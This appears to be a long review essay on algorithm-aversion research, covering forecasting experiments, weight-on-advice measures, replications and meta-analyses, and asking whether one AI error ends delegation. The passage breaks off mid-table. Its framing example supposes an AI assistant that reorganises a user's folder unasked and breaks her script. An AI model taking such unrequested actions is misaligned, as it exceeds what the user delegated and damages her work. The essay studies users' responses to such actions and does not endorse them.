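# Algorithm aversion after an AI error, and whether one failed unrequested action ends delegation

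## What the studies measure: advice, reliance and delegation

Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for choosing a human, or oneself, over an algorithm that is at least as accurate. Most experiments on it concern forecasts, but people now face a similar choice with AI assistants that carry out tasks on a computer. Suppose a user asks an assistant to fix one file. The assistant fixes it but also reorganises the file's folder without being asked, which breaks a script that looks for files in their old places. Does the user stop delegating to the assistant?

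Experimental psychology addresses this question indirectly. In the typical study, a participant makes predictions, learns what a statistical model or another person predicts, and decides how much to use that prediction. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) coined the term "algorithm aversion" in *Algorithm Aversion*, after finding that people who had watched a model err often stopped relying on it. They defined an algorithm as any evidence-based forecasting formula or rule. A broader definition suits assistants better, covering any mechanical procedure that produces a forecast, a recommendation or an action, from a formula worked out on paper to an AI model.

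### From clinical prediction to algorithm aversion

The research began with comparisons between the predictions of experts and formulas. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the first comparison to 1928, when the sociologist Burgess studied 3,000 parolees from Illinois prisons. For each man he counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and previous offences, experts considered favourable, and he used the count as a prediction. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at identifying the men who would succeed on parole and much worse at identifying those who would fail, and they left a sizable fraction of cases undecided.

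In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the roughly 20 such comparisons then available. In clinical prediction a person weighs the facts in his or her head, and in statistical prediction a formula or table combines them. By Grove and Meehl's later count, the formula equalled or beat the person in every study, including one that Meehl had first scored for the clinicians because of inflated statistics. The book caused considerable anxiety among clinicians and prompted a series of new comparisons. Grove and Meehl complained in 1996 that most professionals still relied on their own judgment.

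The most complete comparison is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was on average about 10% more accurate than clinicians' predictions. In a 1996 paper on the same data, Grove and Meehl counted one method as better only if the gap was at least as large as that between hit rates of 50% and 60%. By that rule, formulas did better in 64 studies, clinicians did better in 8, and the other 64 were roughly level, even though clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the studies.

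So preferring human judgment is not always a mistake. In nearly half of those studies it would have reduced accuracy only a little, though Grove and Meehl would still choose the formula in those cases because it is cheaper. A study can therefore show aversion in the strict sense only if the algorithm is known to be at least as good at the task as the human alternative. Dietvorst and colleagues built a statistical model from the same data their participants saw and checked that it made smaller errors than the participants did.

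### Two measures of reliance

Reliance means how far a person's decision follows an adviser or a tool. It is a behaviour, and stated trust is a poor substitute for it because people can praise an adviser and then ignore the advice. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a meta-analysis of preferences between AI and humans, codes behavioural and attitudinal outcomes separately. The experiments mostly use two behavioural measures.

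One measure is an all-or-nothing choice with money at stake. In the first study by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants acted as admissions officers and predicted business-school applicants' percentile rank among their classmates. Before ten paid rounds, they chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would count for all ten. Each forecast within 5 percentiles of the actual result earned a dollar. Participants could not use the model only for hard cases or average its forecasts with their own. In two later studies in the same paper, the choice applied to a single forecast.

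The other measure is weight on advice, which records how far a person moves. The participant gives a first estimate, sees the advice, and gives a final estimate. Then

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose someone first guesses 40, hears advice of 60 and settles on 50. The weight is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5, meaning the person moved halfway to the advice. A final answer of 40 would give a weight of 0, and 60 would give 1. An answer of 65 would give 1.25, but Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, followed the usual practice of lowering weights above 1 to 1 and raising negative ones to 0. The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and when the two are close, a small change can produce a large weight. Someone who moves from 58 to 59 after advice of 60 also scores 0.5.

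People tend to take less advice than would serve them. When a single adviser is about as good a judge as the person being advised, averaging their two estimates is usually best, which means giving the advice a weight of 0.5. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. The best weight also depends on the adviser. In one experiment, Logg and her colleagues told participants that an algorithm's figure drew on the estimates of 314 people, and they argue that the sensible weight on such a figure is close to 1.

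Giving little weight to an algorithm's advice doesn't prove that someone distrusts algorithms, because the same person might have discounted a human's advice too. Logg and colleagues therefore gave everyone the same number and varied only its label. Some participants read that an algorithm had estimated the weight of a man in a photograph at 163 pounds, and others read that 163 pounds was the average guess of earlier participants. Any difference in how far the two groups moved their own estimates toward that number must then come from the label. Algorithm appreciation means giving more weight to advice believed to come from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person.

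A small change of opinion can look large when measured by choice and small when measured by weight on advice. Someone who thinks the model is slightly better than she is will choose it for all ten rounds. If one bad forecast persuades her that it is slightly worse, she will choose it for none, while her weight on its advice might fall only from 0.5 to 0.45. The choice also compares the model with the participant's own judgment, which people tend to overrate, so she may reject the model because she is overconfident in herself. Weight on advice cannot test this because people cannot take advice from themselves, so Logg and colleagues had to use the choice to compare an algorithm with the participant's own judgment.

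*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the United States Military Academy with the general public on an identification task with a decision aid. It counted every rejection of correct advice as algorithm aversion, and found rates of 45.1% in one sample and 44.4% in the other. The paper acknowledges that this measure cannot distinguish active distrust of the system from ordinary confidence in one's first answer, so similar rates could occur even if no respondent distrusted the system.

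### Three questions about an error

Definitions of aversion differ as much as the measures do. *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion* collects several of them in a table, and they do not all describe the same behaviour: for Dietvorst and colleagues aversion is a choice of the human forecaster over a better algorithm, while for others it is a tendency to discount automated advice. Behind the disagreement lie three questions that are often run together:

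- How much do people rely on an algorithm at the start, before they have seen how it performs?
- How much does that reliance fall once they have seen it make an error?
- Is the fall larger than it would be if a human adviser had made the same error?

Aversion after error means that the same mistake reduces reliance on an algorithm more than reliance on a human adviser. Measuring reliance only before or only after the error can miss this. In an invented example, people initially give an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.50 and a human adviser's 0.35, and both weights drop to 0.30 after the two advisers make the same mistake. The algorithm's weight has fallen by 0.20 and the human's by 0.05, a difference of 0.15. A researcher who looked only at the initial weights would find algorithm appreciation, and one who looked only at the final weights would find no difference. Comparing the changes would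 give strong evidence of aversion after error.

An adviser whose advice gets more weight before an error has more weight to lose after it. If the algorithm's weight fell from 0.50 to 0.40 and the human's from 0.35 to 0.28, the algorithm would lose more in absolute terms (0.10 against 0.07), but each would lose a fifth of its initial weight. Whether that counts as a harsher reaction to machines depends on whether absolute or proportional loss is the right comparison, and a study can make either comparison only if it measures both advisers before and after the error.

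Readers of the 2015 paper have often missed these distinctions. Logg and colleagues point out that it concerns the effect of seeing an algorithm err, but that other researchers cite it as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general. Participants in that paper who had seen no forecasts from either the model or the human mostly preferred the model or were indifferent. Prahl and Van Swol (2017), in *Understanding algorithm aversion*, likewise did not find that people used human advice more than automated advice overall, and looked separately at what happened after bad advice. The experts Meehl encountered in the 1950s showed low initial reliance, doubting that a formula could outdo them at all, even without seeing it fail.

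The largest pooled results also concern initial reliance. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants and found a mild average aversion to AI among consumers (Cohen's d = −0.21, about a fifth of a standard deviation). They hold that this resistance depends heavily on context, changes quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* covers more than 160 studies and over 80,000 participants. According to MIT Sloan's summary, it finds that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task doesn't need personal tailoring. Both papers help show how a user is likely to feel about AI at first, but an average of general preferences, even from a large sample, doesn't estimate the effect of one visible mistake.

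### Advice, delegation and permission

The assistant in the opening example acted without giving advice, and the result was in place before the user had formed any view of it. Most of the experimental evidence comes from people receiving advice, and this difference affects how the studies calculate reliance.

A person who takes advice still makes the decision. Rearranging the formula gives final estimate = first estimate + weight × (advice − first estimate), so the adviser's error affects the final estimate only in proportion to the weight. If the truth and the first estimate are both 40 and the advice is 60, a weight of 0.5 turns the adviser's error of 20 into a final error of 10, and ignoring the advice leaves no error.

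Delegation means handing a decision or a task to another agent, whose result, including any error, stands in full unless somebody reverses it. The paid choice in the 2015 experiments is closer to delegation than to advice, because participants who chose the model had to accept its forecasts unchanged. They had no outcome control, which is the power to change an algorithm's output. Outcome control does not include influence over how someone builds the algorithm or over the data that go into it. The user with the broken script may have a good deal of outcome control if a backup makes it easy to restore the folder, but very little if the old arrangement is gone.

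The user delegated one task, fixing the file, and the assistant did it properly. Reorganising the folder was an unrequested action, meaning something an assistant does on its own initiative that the instruction did not ask for, so neither advice nor delegation quite describes it. Such actions depend on permission to act unasked, meaning what a user lets an assistant do without first asking. She can change that permission without changing which tasks she hands over, for example by still sending the assistant files to fix but telling it to leave everything else alone. She might instead let it tidy as it likes but give it only files that do not matter much, or she might stop using it.

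The standard measures fit this last case badly. Weight on advice needs a first estimate, and the user had none because she had never considered whether the folder needed reorganising. The paid choice assumes a task that somebody has to do, by hand or by model, but nobody had to reorganise the folder. An experiment that recorded only whether she assigned the next file to the assistant would show no change, even if she had just withdrawn every permission it had. The human comparison should also be a colleague who fixed the file and rearranged the folder without saying anything, rather than one who merely gave a wrong answer.

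Among meta-analyses, *From Tools to Agents* comes closest to this. It pools 287 effect sizes from more than 119,000 people and covers AI both as a tool and as an agent that can make decisions with some autonomy. It examines what drives people to accept AI, so it bears more on initial reliance than on how people respond to a failure. For the user in the example, "stops delegating" can mean that she no longer gives the assistant files to fix, or that she still does but no longer lets it touch anything else. An experiment on forecasts gives much more direct evidence about the first meaning.

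## The case that visible errors drive people away from algorithms

The main evidence that people stop handing tasks to an algorithm after seeing it fail comes from five experiments that Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2015. Their paper opens with the example of a driver who expects traffic, leaves her usual route and gets to work 20 minutes late. Most people in her position would shrug it off and go on trusting their own judgment, but if a GPS had recommended the detour, many would be reluctant to follow it the next time.

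The researchers suspected that people generally lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. Since every forecaster makes mistakes, people who have seen an algorithm's record would then choose it less often than people who know nothing about it, even when the record shows that it beats the human alternative.

### The two forecasting tasks

In Study 1, the admissions task described earlier, 361 participants in a university laboratory predicted each applicant's rank from eight facts, such as test scores, interview quality and work experience. The rank combined grades, classmates' respect, the prestige of the first employer, and promotions and raises in the two years after graduation. The researchers also told participants about a statistical model that "thoughtful analysts" had built from the records of hundreds of past students.

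Before the paid rounds, the researchers assigned each participant at random to one of four groups:

- The control group saw no forecasts and went straight to the choice between the model and themselves.
- The human group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true result after each one.
- The model group made no practice forecasts but saw 15 of the model's, each with the true result.
- The model-and-human group made 15 practice forecasts and saw their own, the model's and the true result each time.

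Studies 3a and 3b used a task that gave the model a much larger advantage. Participants ranked US states from 1 to 50 by their number of departing airline passengers in 2011, using five facts such as population and the number of major airports. There were 10 practice forecasts instead of 15, and one paid forecast, which earned $1 if it was exactly right and 15 cents less for each rank of error. Study 3a had 410 participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk (Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks), and Study 3b repeated it with 1,036.

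People's average error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's for the applicants and 90% to 97% larger for the airline passengers. In Study 3b, people who saw both sets of forecasts missed a state's true rank by 8.3 places on average, compared with 4.4 for the model. Participants in every group of every study would have earned more by choosing the model. Of the 741 people across the five studies who saw both records, 610 (82%) had good evidence of this, because the model had the smaller average error in the practice rounds.

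### How many people left the model

*Reproducing the original findings* reanalyzes the original data and counts how many people in each group of Study 3b chose the model for the paid forecast.

| What participants saw first | Chose the model | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No forecasts (control) | 145 of 267 | 54% |
| Their own forecasts | 157 of 261 | 60% |
| The model's forecasts | 111 of 253 | 44% |
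| Both | 106 of 255 | 42% |

Of the 528 people who had not seen the model perform, 302 (57%) chose it, compared with 217 (43%) of the 508 who had. The difference is 14.5 percentage points, or about a quarter of the first group's share. The 95% confidence interval from these counts is roughly 8 to 21 points, and in the reanalysis, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3 times in a million.

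Seeing human mistakes had no comparable effect. People who had made practice forecasts, and so had seen their own errors, chose the model 51% of the time, compared with 49% for people who had not. That difference is well within chance.

The choices of the 255 people who saw both records are the hardest to explain if good results normally attract users. About nine in ten of them had seen the model do better than they did, yet they chose it less often than any other group. On average, the model's forecast would have earned a participant 49 cents and the participant's own forecast 30 cents. Dietvorst and colleagues excluded the minority who had beaten the model to check whether they were responsible for the result. The people who had seen the model outperform them were still less likely to choose it than those who had never seen it perform. The difference was statistically significant in Studies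 1, 3b and 4, but not in Study 3a (p = 0.11).

Study 2 put all 206 of its participants in the model-and-human group and varied how they earned money. Some earned a dollar for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth, some for each forecast within 20, and some earned more the smaller their average error was. Most still chose their own forecasts. People with the 20-percentile target were the least willing to use the model. The easier target raised their confidence in their own forecasts (3.20 on a five-point scale, against 2.67 for everyone else) but hardly changed their confidence in the model. All participants had seen the model, so the study can show that use was low but not how much seeing the model reduced it.

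In all of these studies, participants chose between the model and themselves, so the result could reflect vanity. Study 4 matched each of 354 new participants with someone from Study 1, showed them exactly what that person had seen, and had them choose between the model's forecasts and that person's. As before, seeing the model perform made people less likely to choose it. A comparison across the two experiments suggests that people were more willing overall to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves, though the researchers advise caution because different people took part at different times. Vanity may therefore add to the effect, but it can't fully explain it. Study 4 is also closer to the decision of whether to give a job to an AI assistant or to a colleague.

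### What happened to confidence

Participants rated their confidence in the model's forecasts and in the human's from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot). The table compares people who saw neither record with people who saw both, in the four studies that had both groups.

| Study | Confidence in the model: saw nothing | Saw both | Confidence in the human: saw nothing | Saw both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (applicants) | 3.04 | 2.63 | 2.70 | 2.66 |
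| 3a (airlines) | 3.40 | 3.29 | 2.85 | 3.03 |
| 3b (airlines) | 3.75 | 3.36 | 2.92 | 2.90 |
| 4 (applicants, another person) | 3.30 | 2.87 | 3.11 | 2.97 |

Dietvorst and colleagues compared everyone who had seen the model perform with everyone who had not. Those who had seen it were significantly less confident in it in all four studies. The same comparison for the human forecaster showed a significant drop in confidence only in Study 4, where the human was a stranger. This fits the GPS story well, since the human made larger errors than the model.

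They then ran a mediation analysis, a statistical check on whether an intermediate variable could account for an effect. In every study, lower confidence in the model accounted for part of the drop in people choosing it, but they found no sign that confidence in the human accounted for any of the drop. The timing weakens this result a little, because participants rated their confidence after they had chosen. Someone who had just chosen herself over the model may have rated it lower to justify her choice. Random assignment still shows that seeing the model changed both the ratings and the choices, but not that the change in confidence came first.

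Confidence also doesn't fully explain the behaviour. In Study 3b, people who had seen both their own record and the model's remained more confident in the model than in themselves (3.36 versus 2.90). They expected the model to be off by 6.5 ranks on average and themselves by 8.3, but 58% of them bet on themselves. The pattern also appears when participants are grouped by their individual confidence. Most of those who were equally confident in the two forecasters chose the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform. People generally chose the model only if they were more confident in it.

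Among people with the same gap in confidence between the model and the human, those who had seen the model perform were still less likely to choose it, especially if they already rated the human higher. Dietvorst and colleagues offer two possible reasons. A confidence rating may mean less from someone who has never seen the model perform, or a five-point scale may not capture how strongly people dislike a model they have seen make mistakes. The data do not settle which is right. If the second is, then asking users how much they trust a tool after a failure would understate how many are about to stop using it.

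### Expecting near-perfection

One proposed reason that a small error reduces confidence in a model more than a large error reduces confidence in a person is that people start out expecting far too much of a machine. In Study 3b, the control group guessed on average that the model would rank 30.4 of the 50 states perfectly, or 61%. It ranked 6.0 perfectly, or 12%. The group expected to get 16.7 states right themselves, but people actually got 2.2. People who had seen both records gave lower estimates that were still too high, at 15.8 perfect forecasts for the model and 8.6 for themselves.

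Some of the fall in confidence was therefore sensible. Someone who thinks a formula gets most answers exactly right, and then finds that it gets one in eight, ought to think less of it. In Study 1, the control group believed that the model's forecasts landed within 5 percentiles of the truth 47% of the time. The estimate was 28% among people who had seen only the model perform and 37% among people who had seen both records. The model's average earnings imply a true rate of about 18%, so all three groups overestimated its accuracy. The mistake was to then prefer a forecaster who was worse.

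In Study 3b, participants cut the number of perfect forecasts they expected from the model and from themselves by about half. The drop was larger for the model, about 15 states compared with about 8, because they had expected more from it. They still expected the model to do much better than they would, so falling expectations do not by themselves explain why people moved to the worse forecaster.

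Participants in every group, even those in which few people chose the model, thought the model more likely than the human to make a perfect prediction. This contradicts the idea that people choose a human because they want a chance of being exactly right and think only a human can achieve it. In Study 3b, Dietvorst and colleagues found that even among people who thought the model would get more states exactly right than they would, 63% chose the model if they had not seen it perform and 55% if they had. The drop was smaller than in the whole sample but still significant.

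There is also some direct evidence against simple disappointment as the explanation. Study 3a asked people how the model had done compared with their expectations, on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better). The average was 2.99 among people who had seen only the model perform and 3.11 among those who had seen both records, so neither group reported much disappointment. They answered after choosing and making the paid forecast, and may by then have forgotten what they first expected. Still, the perfection account rests on plainly inflated expectations that then fell, not on people saying the model had let them down.

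### Believing that only people learn

Another proposed reason is that people may expect a person to learn from a mistake but a formula to repeat it. Participants' ratings in Studies 2 to 4 broadly fit this explanation. They compared the model with the human on several attributes, on a scale from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (the human is much better). They favoured the human at learning from mistakes, with averages between 3.67 and 3.91, and at getting better with practice (3.63 to 3.85). They favoured the model at weighing information consistently (2.05 to 2.49) and at avoiding obvious mistakes (2.55 to 2.68).

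So people's complaint was that the model would not improve, not that it was careless. Dietvorst and colleagues collected these ratings for exploration and did not test whether the people who doubted that models learn were the ones who abandoned the model. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) later ran seven preregistered studies of this doubt, fixing their analysis plans before collecting data.

Whatever its effect on choices, the belief would have been a poor guide in these tasks. Participants got no feedback during the paid rounds, so they could learn only during practice. In Study 2, where everyone practised with feedback, the average human error fell only from 29.1 percentiles in the 15 practice rounds to 28.6 in the paid ones. The model, which could not learn between rounds, had an average error of 22.6 in both.

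### Repeating the result

The researchers report in a footnote that they had seen weaker results in similar studies run before Study 3a, so they ran Study 3b with two and a half times as many people to make sure that the result was not due to chance. The result held in the larger sample. Study 3a is the least convincing of the four comparisons, with a significant but modest effect (p = 0.03 for the model-and-human group against those who had not seen the model).

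*Replication report resources*, a guide to planning replications, describes a 2021 experiment by Jung and Seiter as the only published replication of Study 3b and reports a similar effect size. In that experiment, 67% of people who had seen no forecasts chose the algorithm, compared with 47% of those who had seen both records. In the original, the shares were 54% and 42%. The newer participants, also from Mechanical Turk, were more willing to use an algorithm at the outset and slightly more willing after seeing its errors, but the drop was larger, about 20 points instead of 13, because higher initial reliance left more room for a decline. If the public's initial view of AI keeps improving, visible errors could cause larger drops in use even while more people than before keep using AI after seeing them.

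*Blame the Machine?* (Maasland and Weißmüller, 2022) is a partial replication in a different setting. Maasland and Weißmüller asked 288 young professionals and graduate students in Germany to imagine that they ran IT at a large company. Participants had to predict the future performance of ten software engineers, either to choose whom to promote or to choose whom to dismiss, and could hand the predictions to an algorithm. Some first completed ten practice rounds that showed them the algorithm's prediction next to each employee's real score.

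Without the practice rounds, 47 of 158 people (30%) handed the task to the algorithm, compared with 19 of 130 (15%) with them. The 15-point drop is almost the same as in Study 3b, but it halved the share of people using the algorithm because so few had wanted it to begin with. Maasland and Weißmüller had expected people to pass the unpleasant choice of whom to dismiss to the machine, but found no clear sign of this. Practice reduced delegation for both kinds of decision, significantly for promotions (29% to 10%) and less certainly for dismissals (31% to 18%).

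This experiment's numbers match the 2015 result, but they support it less firmly than they appear to. The algorithm's average error was 20.0 points on a 100-point scale and the participants' was 20.7, so people who rejected the algorithm gave up very little accuracy. Only half of the 574 people who started the experiment finished it, and fewer finished in the groups with practice rounds, which took longer. If people who liked to delegate were also quicker to give up, the practice groups would have lost more of them. No group saw only human errors, so the experiment shows that seeing an algorithm's record can put people off using it, but not that a person with the same record would have fared better.

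### A fall that is steeper than for people

That comparison with a human adviser is central to this view. Prahl and Van Swol made it by measuring how much participants used advice, instead of giving them an all-or-nothing choice. Participants did not favour human advice overall, but after receiving bad advice they reduced their use of the automated adviser significantly more than their use of the human one.

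*Mortal Versus Machine* (Prahl, 2018), a dissertation that includes this study and two later ones, measures reliance by how far a person's estimate shifts, much as weight on advice does. This adds to the 2015 experiments because participants can lower their reliance slightly, so the sharper drop cannot be an artefact of forcing them to accept or reject everything.

The participants also said they had much more in common with the human adviser than with the automated one, even though they had no relationship with either. This suggests a reason for the difference unrelated to accuracy, which is that people may excuse a mistake more readily when they can imagine making it themselves, as the driver in the GPS story does. The experiment did not isolate that as the cause.

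Across his three studies, Prahl reports that people judged automated advisers more harshly than human ones after bad advice, and that the difference was greater when the automated adviser had replaced a human. The second finding matters in workplaces, where an AI assistant often takes over work that a colleague used to do. Users who remember the colleague can compare the assistant with them, which seems to make its errors look worse.

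The view also explains why experiments without feedback often find no aversion. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which people evaluated answers to economic questions and were sometimes told whether a human or an algorithm had written them. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers. They had not seen either source fail, so by the argument of the 2015 paper they had no particular reason to turn against the algorithm.

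### Limits of the evidence

None of the 2015 experiments tested the effect of one error. Participants saw 10 or 15 forecasts with feedback, most of them wrong to some degree. At the model's usual rate, someone who watched 15 applicant forecasts saw about 12 miss by more than 5 percentiles, the limit for earning money. Someone who watched 10 airline forecasts saw about nine that were not exactly right. A short run of mostly imperfect forecasts caused the 14.5-point drop in Study 3b, and the design cannot show how much each miss contributed. A single glaring failure might do more damage than nine small ones, or much less.

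No group saw a flawless model, either. Dietvorst and colleagues write of people seeing an algorithm "perform (and therefore err)", because on these tasks the two always went together. Watching the model could have taught people more than that it makes mistakes, such as how unpredictable airline traffic is. The human group could also have learned how hard the task was, but its members did not turn away from the model, which makes this explanation less likely. Still, the comparison measures the effect of seeing a whole record, not of seeing an error alone.

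Participants had to rely entirely on one forecaster, so those who wanted only to overrule the model occasionally may have chosen their own forecasts to keep that option. In ordinary use, people rarely have to make such a permanent choice. In their 2018 follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same researchers tested what happens when people can adjust the model's forecasts.

In Study 3b, 57% of participants who had seen none of the model's mistakes chose it, compared with 43% of those who had watched it make repeated mistakes. That drop is costly for an organisation with thousands of forecasters, but it is far from everyone giving up on the model. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that seeing errors cannot be the only cause of algorithm aversion, since many people in their studies avoided the model without seeing it err and many others kept using it after they had.

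The studies also covered a limited range of accuracy. The model's average error was never much below half of the human's. Dietvorst and colleagues presume that people would stick with an algorithm despite its mistakes if its advantage were large enough, but they did not find how large it would have to be. In 2015 they thought the question not very urgent, because algorithms rarely outperformed human forecasters by more than the model they had tested. An assistant that does in a minute what would take its user an hour may have a far larger advantage, in time saved as well as accuracy. By contrast, participants who gave up the model in these experiments lost less than a dollar on average and still had to make only the same quick guess.

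## The case that people readily rely on algorithms

In the 2015 experiments, people who had not yet seen any forecasts mostly preferred the model or had no preference. Logg and colleagues think this is how people usually respond to algorithms. They argue that anecdotes, beginning with Meehl's about sceptical clinicians, convinced researchers that people distrust algorithms, and that nobody tested this belief for decades.

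The tests gave mixed results, and Logg and her colleagues suspect that several of them measured something other than aversion to algorithms. Besides people's overconfidence in their own judgment, they point to the human advisers that the studies compared with algorithms. Nobody knows how much weight a single expert's opinion deserves, so a patient who follows a doctor instead of an algorithm has not clearly made a mistake. Someone who asks friends for film recommendations instead of using a website may reasonably think that her friends know her taste better.

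### The same advice under two labels

Their own method avoids these complications by putting two labels on identical advice. In the first three experiments, the advice was an average of earlier participants' estimates. The researchers could truthfully credit it to people or to an algorithm, because averaging is a simple algorithm.

The tasks ranged from factual to very personal. In the first, 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph. The advice was 163 pounds, close to his actual weight of 164. In the second, 215 people predicted where ten songs would place on that week's Billboard Hot 100, using a graph of each song's earlier positions. In the third, 286 people read a description of a man called Mike or a woman called Julia and saw a photograph of a possible date. They predicted how attractive and funny Mike or Julia would find that person, and how much he or she would enjoy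 a dinner together.

Two further experiments used a different human adviser. In one, the adviser was a single earlier participant instead of a group. In the other, participants read that the algorithm drew on estimates from 314 people and that the human adviser was one of them, picked at random.

| Task | Participants | Weight on advice labelled "algorithm" | Weight on advice labelled as human |
|---|---|---|---|
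| Man's weight, group of people as adviser | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Song ranks | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Man's weight, one person as adviser | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Visual estimate, 314 people against one | 671 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

Labeling advice as coming from an algorithm raised the weight people gave it by 0.10 to 0.16 every time. In the experiment with a single human adviser, a third group of 52 people saw both descriptions and chose which adviser to hear from. Of these, 39 chose the algorithm, so the preference did not depend on seeing only one label.

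People still used the algorithm's advice much less than they should have. In the last experiment in the table, the best weight was about 1 for the algorithm's advice and 0.5 for the single person's. Participants preferred the algorithm, but they fell short of the best weight by 0.66 for its advice and by only 0.26 for the person's.

The size of the effect did not depend on age, although the first experiment was a limited test of this because half its participants were 28 or younger. People who were more comfortable with numbers gave the algorithm's advice more weight, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.21).

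The researchers also asked 119 academics, recruited mainly through the mailing list of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making, to predict the matchmaking result, and offered a $100 bonus for accuracy. The academics had seen the study materials and an explanation of how people normally respond to advice. On average they expected participants to give the human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but participants had given it a little over 0.1 less. Senior researchers were no more accurate than graduate students. The people most familiar with this literature had therefore come to expect aversion in general.

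### Where the preference weakened

People's preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was their own judgment. Logg and her colleagues reused the airline-passenger task from the 2015 paper, in the version where participants see no forecasts beforehand, and added a group who chose between the model and another participant. In that group of 206 people, 88% staked their bonus on the model, compared with 66% of the 197 who chose between the model and themselves.

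Both groups were about equally confident in the model (3.80 and 3.72 on a five-point scale), but people had more confidence in themselves (2.86 on average) than in somebody else (2.53). The 66% is very close to the 67% that Jung and Seiter later found among people who had seen no forecasts, so in two newer samples, about two-thirds of people started out willing to use this model over their own judgment.

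The other condition was professional forecasting experience. The researchers recruited 70 people who worked in US national security, most of them government employees or contractors, and compared them with 301 people from Mechanical Turk. Everyone estimated the weight of the man in the photograph and the probability of three events in 2016 and 2017: that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in a year, that a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack, and that Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union. The Mechanical Turk participants gave the algorithm's advice more weight than the human advice, while the professionals gave little weight to either.

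Logg and her colleagues conclude that this made the professionals less accurate, since when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, ordinary participants made better forecasts than the professionals did. The conclusion depends on only three events, and with different ones the professionals' caution could easily have looked wise. The paper scores forecasts by their squared error, from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a completely wrong one. The advice scored 0.08 on Tesla, 0.42 on Britain and 1.55 on sanctions. It had put the chance of sanctions at 12%, but governments imposed them two days before the deadline. Its average score was 0.68, worse than the 0.50 that answering 50% to every question would have earned.

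The professionals differed from the online sample in age and gender as well as experience. They were older on average, and 67 of the 70 were men. Their behaviour is better described as reluctance to take advice than as aversion to algorithms. It could still matter for AI assistants, because a programmer asking for help with code is in some ways more like the professionals than like someone guessing a stranger's weight.

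### Why both findings can be true

These results are compatible with aversion after error, and Logg and her colleagues present them that way. None of their participants learned how accurate the advice was before deciding how much to use it, so the experiments measure initial reliance, not the drop in reliance after an error that the 2015 paper reported.

The alternative to the algorithm also differed. In most of Logg's experiments it was strangers who were no better qualified than the participant, while in most of the 2015 experiments it was the participant. That difference alone changed the share choosing the model by 22 percentage points in Logg's data. It cannot explain the whole effect of seeing errors, because Dietvorst and colleagues also found that effect when the alternative was another person.

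Logg and her colleagues name two articles that misread the 2015 paper as evidence of a general aversion to algorithms. Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin cite it as showing that people reject models in favour of their own judgment, and Prahl and Van Swol cite it as showing that people trust humans more than computers. Such citations make it less surprising that the 119 academics guessed wrong.

A conference paper, *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?*, reports that there is little evidence of aversion in experiments like Logg's. It also treats seeing the algorithm perform as a precondition for aversion.

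Logg and her colleagues also defend studying people who have no feedback. Some forecasts, such as those about climate or conflict between nations, take years or decades to prove right or wrong, and an employer never learns how the rejected applicant would have done. Many real decisions about algorithms therefore resemble their experiments more than the 2015 ones. By contrast, the user whose assistant has moved her files gets feedback quickly, when her script breaks.

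### Reliance after a visible error

Some evidence suggests that the preference for algorithms can survive mistakes. In *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga found that 84 participants considered expert systems (programs that reason from stored rules) more objective and rational than human advisers who gave the same argument. According to Logg and her colleagues, a follow-up showed that the preference persisted after people saw the system err.

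That follow-up supports the claim less directly than the citation suggests. *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice* (Dijkstra, 1999) set out to explain such agreement with the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a theory of persuasion in which people sometimes examine an argument carefully and sometimes accept it on superficial cues. People who accept wrong advice may not have noticed that it is wrong, whereas participants in the 2015 experiments saw the true answer next to each forecast and could not miss the error. Agreement with bad advice is therefore good evidence of excessive reliance, but weak evidence of how people react when they discover the mistake.

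A German experiment, Daschner and Obermaier's *Algorithm aversion?* (2022), tests that reaction much better. It had 389 people at a public university forecast a week's demand for a product in two countries, using charts of the previous 14 weeks. Participants were told that their advice came from either an algorithm or a colleague at the same firm, but the numbers were the same in both cases. After the first forecast, they saw how far off they and the adviser had been, then forecast for the second country. The change in the weight they gave the advice between the two forecasts therefore measures their response to a single observed result.

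The researchers also varied how accurate the advice was. A trial run with 145 other people had shown that participants would miss by about 11% on average. One group received advice that was off by 5.41%, a second by 10.70% (about as accurate as the participants), and a third by 15.10%.

| Error in the advice | Colleague: weight before feedback | After | Algorithm: weight before feedback | After |
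|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.41% (better than participant) | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 10.70% (about equal) | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| 15.10% (worse) | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.28 |

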